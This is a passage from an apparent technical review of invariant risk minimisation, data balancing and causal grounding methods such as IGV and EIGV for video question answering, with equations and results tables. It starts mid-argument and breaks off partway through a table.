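Adding more environments of this kind doesn't help, because for a fixed predictor both sides of the equation change linearly with colour's error rate. A predictor that satisfies the equation at two rates therefore satisfies it at every rate. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 would keep choosing this predictor no matter how many environments they added, as long as colour was wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

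The damage is limited, though, because all three predictors are equally accurate. They all follow shape when the cues disagree and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on an image version of the task, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM.

They also found that the original comparison had favoured IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings partly by its test accuracy, and ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues instead picked the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective, its test loss was notably higher than that of a predictor that always outputs zero.

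Sampling error causes a further difficulty. Suppose shape is wrong in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the examples in three training environments, although the true rate is 25% in all of them. With small differences like these, and similar ones in colour, no predictor better than one that always outputs zero can satisfy the penalty condition exactly. The developer needs a $\lambda$ large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough to allow for sampling error.

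### A proposed repair

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to the indirect way in which IRM makes environments agree. It never compares them with each other. Each environment separately has to match the model's output to the average label, and agreement follows because the output means the same thing everywhere. IRMv1 weakens the requirement to

$$\mathbb{E}_e[o\,y]=\mathbb{E}_e[o\,\sigma(o)]$$

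where $\sigma(o)$ is the average label that the output stands for. The right-hand side is now an average over the environment's own data, so it can differ between environments, and the left-hand side can differ with it.

Their alternative, MRI-v1, compares the environments directly and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[o\,y]=\mathbb{E}_{e_2}[o\,y]$$

In the two-input example, suppose shape indicates $+1$, and let the output be $a$ if colour agrees and $b$ if it disagrees. The signs are reversed when shape indicates $-1$. If colour's error rate is $\beta$, then $\mathbb{E}_e[oy]=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1)$. This expectation is the same for two different values of $\beta$ only if $a=b$, so the model must ignore colour. The repair therefore removes this counterexample. For linear models in general, Huh and Baidya prove that the repair removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than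 spurious features. Their proof does not assume that features are normally distributed.

They tested it on Colored MNIST, on a version where shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and on artificial images in which the shortcut is a texture. They enforced each condition both with the usual penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps a running total of the remaining violation and so doesn't need an ever larger penalty.

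| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | Version with more reliable shapes | Shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| IRMv1, penalty | 23% | 52% | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 63% | 86% | 85% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 90% | 86% |
| ERM with the shortcut made uninformative | 74% | 94% | 86% |

Changing the optimisation method alone raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23% to 66%, so at least some of its poor results come from how developers have trained it. With the better method, MRI-v1 was clearly more accurate only on the texture task, though its test loss was lower on all three tasks.

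MRI-v1 also has its own, stricter condition that the answers and the invariant features must have the same distribution in every environment. This rules out the environments Teney and colleagues made from question types, because "What sport…" and "What color…" questions have different answers.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the conditions of Colored MNIST one at a time. They first changed how much the two training environments differed in how often colour was wrong, keeping the average at 20% of images. IRMv1 did better than chance once the gap reached five percentage points. With wide gaps it came close to 70.6%, the accuracy of the same network trained without colours.

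They then made shape less stable by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. A difference of five points did no harm. At ten points, the same difference as for colour, accuracy fell to about 50%, and beyond that the network increasingly followed colour. IRMv1 evidently favours whichever cue varies less between environments, whether or not that cue is causal.

Choe and colleagues also added a shortcut to film reviews, ending most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. When the pattern was reversed at test time, ERM scored 30.4% and IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as the 61.5% scored by a model trained on unaltered data.

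Grunenwald and colleagues tested a shortcut closer to a natural one, using a collection of 397,000 biographies. The model had to tell two professions apart, one mostly male and one mostly female. The person's gender matched the profession's majority gender in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in none of the test biographies. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM.

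| Professions | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Five pairs with similar meanings, such as physician and nurse | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five pairs with distant meanings, such as rapper and nurse | 58.4% | 85.3% |

ERM relied on gender most when the professions were hard to tell apart by other means. This fits the earlier finding that models rely more on a shortcut when their features contain less information about the true cause.

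The association with gender is real, but the researchers resampled the data to vary its strength and then reversed it. They report that earlier work on inference between sentences found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the experimenters built environments around a known bias. They trained only one linear layer, whereas a large network can also satisfy the penalty by fitting every training example with high confidence. Rescaling its scores then barely changes the loss, so the penalty is near zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses.

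### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Domain generalisation means training on several environments and predicting in a new one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) objected that researchers had compared methods using different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. They built DomainBed, a common test bed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art performance on all seven datasets. Both researchers had helped to invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM.

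They argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On Colored MNIST, for example, a developer who chooses $\lambda$ by the loss on held-out data from the training environments will tend to turn the penalty off, because a model that relies on colour has a lower loss there. Holding out a whole environment imitates the test better, but with two environments, IRM then has only one to train on.

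Some of the disappointing results may be due to environments that share too little for an invariance penalty to compare them. Huh and Baidya give this explanation for their results on VLCS, whose environments differ in image style, and Terra Incognita, whose environments have different natural backgrounds. They found no significant gain over ERM from IRMv1 or MRI-v1 on either dataset. But developers usually want robustness to this kind of difference, so the explanation doesn't make the methods more useful there.

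### When nobody has labelled the environments

Most datasets come as a single pool with no environment labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes a two-stage method for this case. The first stage uses a trained reference model to search for the division of the data that most violates the invariance condition. The second stage runs IRM or a similar method on the resulting environments.

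If the reference model for Colored MNIST relies on colour, the worst division separates the images into two environments, one where colour agrees with the label and one where it doesn't. The link between colour and label is then completely reversed between the two environments, so IRM discards colour. If the reference model relies on shape, the same search splits the images by whether shape agrees with the label, and IRM discards shape. The method therefore depends on ERM having learned the shortcut first.

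Every method needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose that in the pooled data shape and colour each agree with the label 85% of the time, independently of each other once the label is fixed. The pool may combine two hidden environments in which shape agrees with the label 85% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or colour may have been constant while shape varied. Both possibilities produce the same pool, so no algorithm given only the pool can determine which cue is invariant.

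*ZIN* (2022) therefore adds auxiliary information about each example, such as the time or place of a recording. A function of this information gives each example a weight in each of $K$ environments. The method fits a separate classifier in each environment and measures how much better these do than one shared classifier. It chooses the weights that make this difference largest, then trains the model to keep it small. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this method to identify the invariant features in a fairly general setting. IRM's usual conditions still apply, so a recording date helps only if the shortcut's strength changed over time while the annotators' use of words stayed the same.

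### Keeping ERM and changing the data

A developer who can identify the shortcut has simpler options, such as balancing the data. This means either discarding examples until every combination of answer and cue is equally common, or giving the rare combinations more weight. In the earlier example, the encoder reads the action correctly in 80% of videos and the background matches the answer in 90%. After balancing, the background matches in half the videos and carries no information about the answer. The model that minimises the average loss then uses only the action, and scores 80% however the background changes.

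Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing classes and groups matched the best specialised methods on common benchmarks. Balancing also trained faster and added no settings to tune. Group labels mattered much more for choosing between models than for training them, which agrees with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's emphasis on model selection.

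*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data can help max-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large majority group then contains more extreme examples than a small group, and fitting them all can push the classifier towards the spurious feature. Cutting every group to the same size removes this imbalance. The result resembles that of Nagarajan and colleagues, in which a classifier used the background because the exceptions were easier to fit than the whole dataset.

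Another option is to retrain only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that an ERM model often learns the causal features well enough but gives them too little weight in its final decision. The developer freezes the other layers and fits a new last layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. A video model whose features record both the jump and the track would then learn to rely on the jump.

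Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The method could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost.

These methods all depend on someone knowing the cue. IRM needs environment labels instead, which may be easier to get when the data already come from several hospitals or websites. But the case for IRM over balancing is weak when a developer has already found the shortcut and can label it.

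### Causal features against all features

According to the theory behind IRM, predictors based on causes should generalise well to new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, benefits and politics. Because each column has a known meaning, they could use existing research to sort the features by causal role by hand. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, they counted four of 25 features as clearly causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which may also change in response to a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes makes them more likely.

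In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature were more accurate than models using only causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. On the eight tasks with enough training domains to run IRM and REx, these methods typically did no better than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

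Nastl and Hardt say this doesn't contradict the theory. A predictor that uses all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if the other variables can change without limit. But these datasets probably omit many causes, and the changes between their domains are moderate. Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods now have to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

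Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied by examining the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relation with the outcome. In the income task, for example, income's relation to place of birth and race changed greatly between domains, while its relation to many non-causal features was stable. They infer that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that unmeasured variables were interfering. In a simulation where the non-causal features reversed their effect at test time, the causal model performed better.

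The simulation only confirms what the theory implied. The criticism of the real datasets is better, because it explains why the causal models lost. But it relies on seeing how the features behave in the new domain, which a developer can't do in advance. A developer who chose features using the best available causal knowledge would still have ended up with the worse model.

Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, blame hidden confounders, unmeasured variables that affect both the features and the outcome and whose distribution differs between domains. Extra features can carry information about such a variable even when they are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Once a model has this information, the remaining relation between features and outcome changes less from one domain to the next. Their experiments use the same three sets of features:

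| Accuracy in new domains | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

IRM was also less accurate in the original domains, at 71.2% with all features compared with 85.2% for the decision trees, so here it reduced accuracy without improving robustness.

These results only partly carry over to questions about video. A table about diabetes leaves out most of what causes diabetes, whereas an annotator usually answers from the same video that the model receives. The video setting is closer to what IRM assumes, but it is also where ERM has the best chance of succeeding.

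### Invariance across prompts

Lopez-Paz gives two reasons for IRM's weak record. First, a single label provides too few bits of information to show which mechanism produced it. Second, developers had to rely on approximations such as IRMv1. He expects language models to provide more information to compare, because they can write out their reasoning.

In his sketch of prompts as environments, the model itself generates the perspectives. For a set of symptoms, these might be a rheumatologist's, a haematologist's and an endocrinologist's. If the resulting answers have nothing in common, the model gives no final answer. Self-consistency, an established technique, instead repeats the same prompt and takes a majority vote.

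Lopez-Paz acknowledges that perspectives generated by one model are not independent, so an error found throughout its training corpus can persist across all of them. Comparing too many perspectives can also leave an answer with no content. When the question is about a video, the prompts change but the frames stay the same, so a model that answers "race" because it sees a track may well do so from every perspective.

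## How can training single out the part of a video that answers the question?

Li and colleagues vary the video instead of varying the prompt as Lopez-Paz does. Their training method, Invariant Grounding for VideoQA (IGV), makes the model pick out the clips it needs to answer a question (the causal scene). It then replaces the other clips (the complement) with clips from other videos and penalises the model if its answer changes. They justify this with their causal graph, in which the answer doesn't depend on the complement once the question and the causal scene are fixed.

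The training data don't mark which clips hold the evidence, so the losses have to reward the right division.

### Assigning clips to the causal scene

A module called the grounding indicator gives each of the 16 clips two scores for a question $q$. With $v_k$ as the vector for clip $k$ and $g_1,\dots,g_4$ as small networks, the scores are

$$p^{c}_k=\frac{\exp\big(g_1(v_k)\cdot g_2(q)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\exp\big(g_1(v_j)\cdot g_2(q)\big)},\qquad p^{t}_k=\frac{\exp\big(g_3(v_k)\cdot g_4(q)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\exp\big(g_3(v_j)\cdot g_4(q)\big)}$$

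Each clip $k$ has a causal score $p^c_k$ for belonging to the causal scene and a complement score $p^t_k$ for belonging to the complement. The causal scores add up to 1 over the 16 clips, and so do the complement scores.

IGV assigns each clip entirely to one scene, because soft weights would leave the track some influence on the answer. Gradient descent can't learn directly from this hard choice, because a small change in a score usually leaves the choice, and hence the loss, unchanged.

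The usual solution is the Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise to the logarithms of the two scores and picks the larger result, so a clip with a causal score of 0.12 and a complement score of 0.04 joins the causal scene three times out of four. A smooth approximation replaces the hard choice when computing the gradient, so training can still adjust the scores. This produces an estimated causal scene $\hat c$ and an estimated complement $\hat t$ that share no clips. At test time, the model answers from $\hat c$ alone.

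### Three losses

The answering model $f$ makes three predictions for each training example, and each has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{causal}}=-\log f_a(\hat c,q),\qquad L_{\text{comp}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat t,q),\,u\big),\qquad L_{\text{repl}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(v^*,q),\,f(\hat c,q)\big)\big]$$

Here $f_a$ is the probability of the correct answer, $u$ gives every candidate answer the same probability, and $v^*$ is the video after clips from other videos have replaced the complement. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Training minimises

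$$L=L_{\text{causal}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{comp}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{repl}}$$

Suppose the model has selected the three clips of the jump. The causal loss is low if the model answers "jump" from those clips, and the complement loss is low if it cannot tell the answer from the two clips of the track. The replacement loss is low if the answer stays the same when clips of the sea replace those of the track.

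Li and colleagues treat all the videos that receive the same replacement as one environment, so IGV, unlike IRM, doesn't need anyone to collect or label environments. Random replacement also breaks the link between scenery and answer completely, whereas natural environments may only weaken it.

The replacement clips come from a bank of complements taken from other training videos. Li and colleagues require these clips to contain nothing relevant to the question. But the model estimates the complements, so this condition holds only to the extent that the model has divided those videos correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that replacement might introduce new shortcuts.

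The complement loss is harder to justify from the causal graph. The graph has an arrow from the question to the answer, so the question narrows down the answer even when the clips are useless. For "What is the man doing?", a sensible guess would favour common activities, but the uniform target gives "red" the same probability as "jump". This may be why giving the loss too much weight reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply on both datasets when Li and colleagues set the loss's weight, $\lambda_1$, above 5, but it was much less sensitive to $\lambda_2$. On MSVD-QA, the best value for each was about 0.8.

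### If the model selects the wrong clips

If the model mostly answers from actions, training corrects an occasional wrong selection. Suppose the model assigns the jump to the complement in one video. The causal loss is high because the selected clips don't show a jump, and the complement loss is high because the model still confidently answers "jump" from the remaining clips.

The earlier example with two answers shows how a consistent mistake is different. In that example, the encoder identifies the action correctly in 80% of videos, and the background matches the answer in 90%. The table gives the lowest loss the model can reach for each selection, assuming each clip shows either the action or the background but not both.

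| Clips in the causal scene | Causal loss, encoder right 80% of the time | Causal loss, perfect encoder | Complement loss | Replacement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always selects the background can reduce the complement loss to zero by learning to give a uniform answer whenever it sees only action clips. It can reduce the replacement loss to zero by ignoring whatever accompanies the background. The two added losses therefore cannot distinguish the action from the background. That leaves the causal loss, which is the ordinary training error, and with the weaker encoder it favours the background.

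With the perfect encoder the action gives the lower loss, but training may still fail to find it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses this problem in text models, where a selector picks a few sentences and a predictor answers from them. The predictor learns only from what the selector shows it. If the selector begins with the less informative sentence, the predictor becomes good at using that sentence and stays bad at using the other one, so switching would raise the loss. The paper calls this interlocking and gives an example with the following losses:

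| | Predictor fitted to the better sentence | Predictor fitted to the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Changing either module alone can't improve on the bottom-right cell, although both would do better in the top-left cell. Changing the selection gradually doesn't help either. Let $\pi$ be the probability of picking the better sentence. The expected loss is $20-19\pi$ for one predictor and $2+8\pi$ for the other. Even with the better predictor at each value of $\pi$, the loss rises from 2 at $\pi=0$ to about 7.3 at $\pi=2/3$ before falling to 1 at $\pi=1$. The paper proves that the loss under the best predictor is always concave in the selection probabilities, because the expected loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line and the minimum of straight lines is concave. A concave curve can have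 separate minima at its ends.

IGV also trains a selector and a predictor together, and its complement loss could make a wrong selection harder to reverse. In the two-answer example with a perfect encoder, a model that has settled on the background has a causal loss of 0.33. The complement loss has also taught it to answer 50–50 from action clips, so switching to the action would first raise the causal loss to 0.69, though further training could then reduce it to zero. If models learn static scenery before motion, as Li supposes, training would favour the background early on.

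The interlocking paper's remedy is to add a second predictor that reads the whole input through soft attention and shares its scores with the selector, giving the selector some information about sentences it hasn't picked. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024, *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*) argue that earlier remedies only reduce the problem, and they train the two modules separately, using a genetic search. Both studies worked with selection in general or with text, so it remains unclear how often IGV gets stuck on the wrong clips.

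### If the model selects every clip

If the model instead puts the entire video in the causal scene, the whole objective reduces to ERM. The causal loss becomes the usual ERM loss. The complement is empty, so the model only has to give a uniform answer when it receives no clips. There is nothing to replace, so $v^*$ is the original video and the replacement loss is zero.

None of the three losses discourages selecting both kinds of clip. In the table above, doing so gives the lowest total with the weaker encoder and ties with the right selection when the encoder is perfect. Adding clips never raises the best achievable causal loss, because a predictor can ignore the extra ones.

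The formula for the scores imposes a small limit. The causal scores and the complement scores each add up to 1, so the causal score can't exceed the complement score on every one of the 16 clips. But the model can give 15 clips a causal score of 1/15 each and give the last clip a complement score of 1. It then answers from 15 of the 16 clips, which is nearly the same as using the full video.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), an earlier paper on text, lists three conditions that a good selection should meet:

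- Sufficiency means that the selected words predict the answer as well as the full text does.
- Comprehensiveness means that the remaining words predict it clearly worse.
- Compactness means that the selection is short and has few breaks.

It points out that without compactness, selecting the full text is a trivial solution. Its training objective therefore penalises selections that exceed a limit of $s$ words, and also those that start and stop too often. IGV has a loss for sufficiency and one for something like comprehensiveness, but none for compactness. Adding one would be simple, but a fixed limit suits video poorly because some questions can concern a single moment and others the whole sequence of events.

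The same paper also trains a separate predictor to find the answer in the complement, the unselected words, and trains the selector to make that predictor fail. If the predictor does badly, the unselected words probably don't contain the evidence. In IGV, by contrast, the answering model itself learns to give equal probability to every answer when it sees the complement, so it can satisfy the loss by ignoring evidence that is present.

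This difference matters because a selector can encode the answer in its choice of what to select, without selecting the evidence for it. The paper describes a selector that works out the label from the full text, then picks the first word for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor can infer the label from the word's position, so it is always right. The selection is as compact as possible, but it doesn't show why the label is correct. IGV's grounding indicator also sees the whole video, so in principle it could signal "race" or "jump" through its choice of clips. An independent predictor would expose this by finding the answer in the clips left over.

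In practice, IGV doesn't always select the whole video. Li and colleagues show videos in which the selected window moves when the question changes. But they chose these examples from correctly answered questions and don't report how many clips the model selects on average.

### What IGV achieved

Li and colleagues applied IGV to their own answering model and to two existing ones, Co-Mem and HGA. The table gives accuracy for the two models on which they tested the losses separately.

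| Training | Own model, MSVD-QA | Own model, MSRVTT-QA | Co-Mem, MSVD-QA | Co-Mem, MSRVTT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.1% | 36.3% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Causal loss only | 36.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Causal and complement losses | 37.4% | 37.8% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| Causal and replacement losses | 38.2% | 37.4% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| All three losses | 40.8% | 38.3% | 37.7% | 37.3% |

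Adding IGV to HGA raised accuracy from 35.4% to 38.8% on MSVD-QA and from 36.1% to 37.5% on MSRVTT-QA. IGV adds about 10% to the number of parameters, and it increased training time on MSRVTT-QA from 2 hours to 2.6.

This is close to the experiment needed to test the case against ERM, with the same answering model, the same data and a different loss. Choosing clips helps little by itself, so the gain comes from the complement and replacement losses. Li and colleagues describe these two as reinforcing each other. On MSVD-QA with their own model, adding both to the causal loss gains 4.8 points, compared with 1.4 and 2.2 when each is added alone. But in two of the four columns of results, the gain from adding both is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

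On NExT-QA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos averaging 44 seconds, the model with IGV scored 51.3%, against 50.0% for HGA, the best earlier model in the comparison. Its lead over the best earlier result was 1.9 points on descriptive questions and 1.7 on questions about the order of events, but only 0.4 on questions about why or how something happened. This comparison is less informative because the models also differ in design.

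Whether the gains come from dropping shortcuts is less clear. Li and colleagues take IGV's higher accuracy as evidence that it generalises across environments, but they used the official splits of all three datasets, none of which was designed to change the correlations between training and test. If tracks also go with "race" in the test videos, a model that stops using that shortcut should lose accuracy, but IGV gained accuracy. IRM did lose accuracy in Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments when the test data resembled the training set.

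A more likely explanation is that IGV helps a model learn from limited data. A model trained on a small dataset can memorise the videos by their scenery, and constantly changing the scenery makes that harder. This would fit the larger gains on MSVD-QA, the smaller dataset, and would be a real benefit. But ordinary data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its examples, can have the same effect without finding any causal scene. The experiments lack a control model trained with randomly chosen clips replaced. If that model did as well as IGV, the grounding indicator would contribute nothing.

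### Making the answer change with the evidence

IGV penalises a model for changing its answer when the complement changes. The second method, Equivariant and Invariant Grounding (EIGV), adds the converse requirement, which Li and colleagues call equivariance, that the answer must change when the causal scene and the question change. Their example combines a video of a girl riding a horse in a meadow with one of a man surfing in the ocean. Blending the two causal scenes and the two questions should change the answer to a blend of "ride" and "surf", but blending the meadow with the ocean should not affect the answer.

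The model first divides each video into a causal scene $c$ and an environment scene $e$, the second paper's name for the complement. With a prime for the second video, the blends are

$$c^*=\lambda_0c+(1-\lambda_0)c',\qquad q^*=\lambda_0q+(1-\lambda_0)q',\qquad a^*=\lambda_0a+(1-\lambda_0)a'$$

$$e^*=\lambda_1e+(1-\lambda_1)e',\qquad v^*=c^*+e^*$$

The method blends the vectors that represent the clips and questions, not the pixels or words. The ratio $\lambda_0$ is drawn from a symmetric beta distribution, and $\lambda_1$ is drawn separately from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

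Suppose $\lambda_0=0.7$ and $\lambda_1=0.2$. The target answer is 70% "ride" and 30% "surf", and the action is 70% riding and 30% surfing. But the background is 20% meadow and 80% ocean, so a model that relies on it gets the proportions wrong. The model can still tell from the background which two answers are blended, though not how much of each.

This protection again depends on the division. If the model has taken the meadow and the ocean for the causal scenes, the background receives the same ratio as the answer and the action receives the unrelated one. Training then teaches the model to follow the background. And if the model selects every clip, $e$ and $e'$ are empty and the formula reduces to

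$$v^*=\lambda_0v+(1-\lambda_0)v'$$

which is mixup, a standard form of data augmentation that blends two whole examples and their labels. So where IGV can fall back to ERM, EIGV's blending can fall back to mixup.

EIGV also has a contrastive loss. The model divides the blended video again and makes altered versions of it. Replacing the environment scene with random clips gives a positive example, whose answer should stay the same. Replacing the causal scene gives a negative example, and so does pairing the blended video with a random question. If $\mathbf a$ is the vector from which the model would answer the blended question, $\mathbf a^+$ the vector for the positive example and $\mathbf a^-_n$ the vectors for $N$ negative ones, the loss is

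$$L_{\text{CL}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a^+)}{\exp(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a^+)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a^-_n)}$$

This loss is InfoNCE with altered videos and questions as the negative examples, instead of the other captions in a batch. Li and colleagues add it, with a weight of 0.75, to the cross-entropy between the model's output and the blended answer. Accuracy rose with the number of negative examples up to about five.

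Random clips may make the contrast too easy, because a model can distinguish a running track from a kitchen without using much detail from either. Guda, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Understanding For Video Question Answering*, therefore replace scenes with the most similar ones they can find. Combined with extra information about the actions in each video, this improved the best result on NExT-QA by 1.1 points, but that figure doesn't show how much the replacements contributed. Using similar clips is also risky because replacing one jump with another leaves the correct answer unchanged, while the loss treats it as different.

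### Mixup as a control

Mixup is a good control for EIGV because it doesn't require dividing the video into scenes. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on HGA and on MSPAN, a model that combines information from several time scales.

| Training | HGA, MSVD-QA | HGA, NExT-QA | MSPAN, MSVD-QA | MSPAN, NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.6% | 50.0% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| Plain mixup | 38.3% | 51.8% | 41.0% | 52.0% |
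| EIGV's blending only | 39.6% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| EIGV's contrastive loss only | 37.6% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 51.0% |
| Full EIGV | 40.8% | 53.7% | 42.6% | 52.9% |

Plain mixup gives 57% to 72% of the gain from EIGV's blending. Treating the causal scene and the environment scene differently adds another 0.5 to 1.3 points, a small improvement that appears with both models on both datasets. On MSVD-QA, full EIGV also outperformed mixup for every shape of the beta distribution that Li and colleagues tried.

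Full EIGV beats mixup by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but not all of this gain depends on finding the causal scene. Pairing a video with the wrong question doesn't require dividing the clips, and this alone raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points. The comparison also lacks a version that divides the clips at random and blends the two halves in different ratios, so some of the advantage over mixup could come from more varied training examples.

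Differences of about a point call for caution. On MSVD-QA, HGA with ordinary training scores 35.4% in the IGV paper and 36.6% in the EIGV paper, which used a larger image network to extract the features. That gap is about as large as the advantage of EIGV's blending over mixup on the same dataset. It also makes the final HGA scores, 38.8% with IGV and 40.8% with EIGV, an unfair measure of the improvement from one method to the other.

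Like the first paper, the second tests only on the standard splits of MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and NExT-QA. The results show that EIGV improves accuracy on data similar to the training data, but not whether a model trained this way would stop answering "race" if the link between tracks and races disappeared. Li concedes in the thesis that answer accuracy was also the only measure of whether the models had found the right scenes, because the datasets had no human annotations of the evidence.

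Both methods divide a video only by time, so neither can remove a track that appears in the same clips as the jump. A later method in Li's thesis also selects objects within the chosen frames.

### Sufficiency and necessity as a training objective

Li and colleagues want the causal scene to be both sufficient and necessary for the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine these two conditions into a single measure in *Towards the Causal Complete Cause of Multi-Modal Representation Learning*. In their example of recognising ducks, a flat bill is both sufficient and necessary for the label. A duck's feet are sufficient but not necessary, because they are hidden when it swims, while wings are necessary but not sufficient, because other birds have them too.

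Let $Z$ be the learned representation, $c$ a value that leads to the correct label $y$, and $\bar c$ a value that leads to another label. The measure is

$$\begin{aligned}C^3(Z)=\;&P\big(Y_{do(Z=c)}=y\mid Z=\bar c,\,Y\neq y\big)\,P(Z=\bar c,\,Y\neq y)\\&+P\big(Y_{do(Z=\bar c)}\neq y\mid Z=c,\,Y=y\big)\,P(Z=c,\,Y=y)\end{aligned}$$

The first line gives the chance that adding the feature would have made the label "duck" in cases where it was not. The second gives the chance that removing the feature would have changed the label in cases where it was "duck". If adding the feature never changes the label from "duck" to something else, the measure simplifies to $P(Y_{do(Z=c)}=y)-P(Y_{do(Z=\bar c)}=y)$. A feature would then score 0.90 if the label occurred 95% of the time with the feature added and 5% of the time with it removed.

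Nobody can observe what the label would have been if the representation had been different, so the training method approximates it. One branch of the network computes the actual representation, and a second branch uses the gradient of the loss to alter that representation slightly. Training penalises wrong answers from the actual representation and answers that remain correct after the alteration.

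The measure doesn't prevent the method from selecting everything. If $Z$ contains the flat bill and the lake behind it, changing both together still changes the label, so the combination can score as high as the bill alone. To exclude the lake, the method relies on an additional variable that attention computes from all the inputs. Wang and colleagues state that it is independent of the spurious features. This seems doubtful, because the variable is a weighted sum of the same inputs, and nothing in the formula removes a background that appears in more than one of them.

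The objective was tested on recognising scenes from colour and depth images, on classifying pictures with text, and on brain scans, but not on VideoQA. Across seven models on NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor scenes, it raised average accuracy by 6.4 points on clean data and by 5.3 points when random noise corrupted half the samples. It evidently makes these models more accurate, but it did not make them less sensitive to noise. Random noise also differs from a background that starts to suggest the wrong answer.

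### A test under distribution shift

*Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (Mai and Han, 2026) does test under a shift in correlations, although its tasks are judging sentiment, humour and sarcasm from what people say, how they sound and how they look. Its method, CmIR, splits the features of each modality (language, sound or vision) into an invariant part and a spurious part, and predicts from the invariant parts only. In the paper's example, a speaker smiles while making a negative comment, and an ordinary model wrongly classifies the comment as positive.

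Besides the prediction error, the objective has three terms for each modality. One keeps the invariant part the same across environments, another makes the two parts uncorrelated, and a third requires that the two parts together allow the network to reconstruct the original features. Since the data come without environment labels, Mai and Han simulate environments by adding random noise of different strengths:

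$$\tilde X^{(e)}=X+\alpha e\,\varepsilon,\qquad R_{\text{inv}}=\sum_{e_1\neq e_2}\big\|Z_{\text{inv}}^{(e_1)}-Z_{\text{inv}}^{(e_2)}\big\|_1$$

where $e$ numbers the environments, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise and $\varepsilon$ is random.

IRM needs environments in which the strength of the shortcut varies. Adding noise to the features doesn't change how often smiles accompany praise, so the shortcut is equally strong in all of these environments. A smile that remains recognisable through the noise can stay in the invariant part. Mai and Han acknowledge that their simulated environments may not capture the complexity of real shifts.

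The results are still better than this objection suggests. CMU-MOSI contains more than 2,000 video clips of people giving opinions. In its out-of-distribution version, the links between words and sentiment differ from those in training. The table compares CmIR with ITHP, a strong earlier model that uses no causal method.

| | Standard test, positive or negative | Shifted test, positive or negative | Standard test, seven levels | Shifted test, seven levels |
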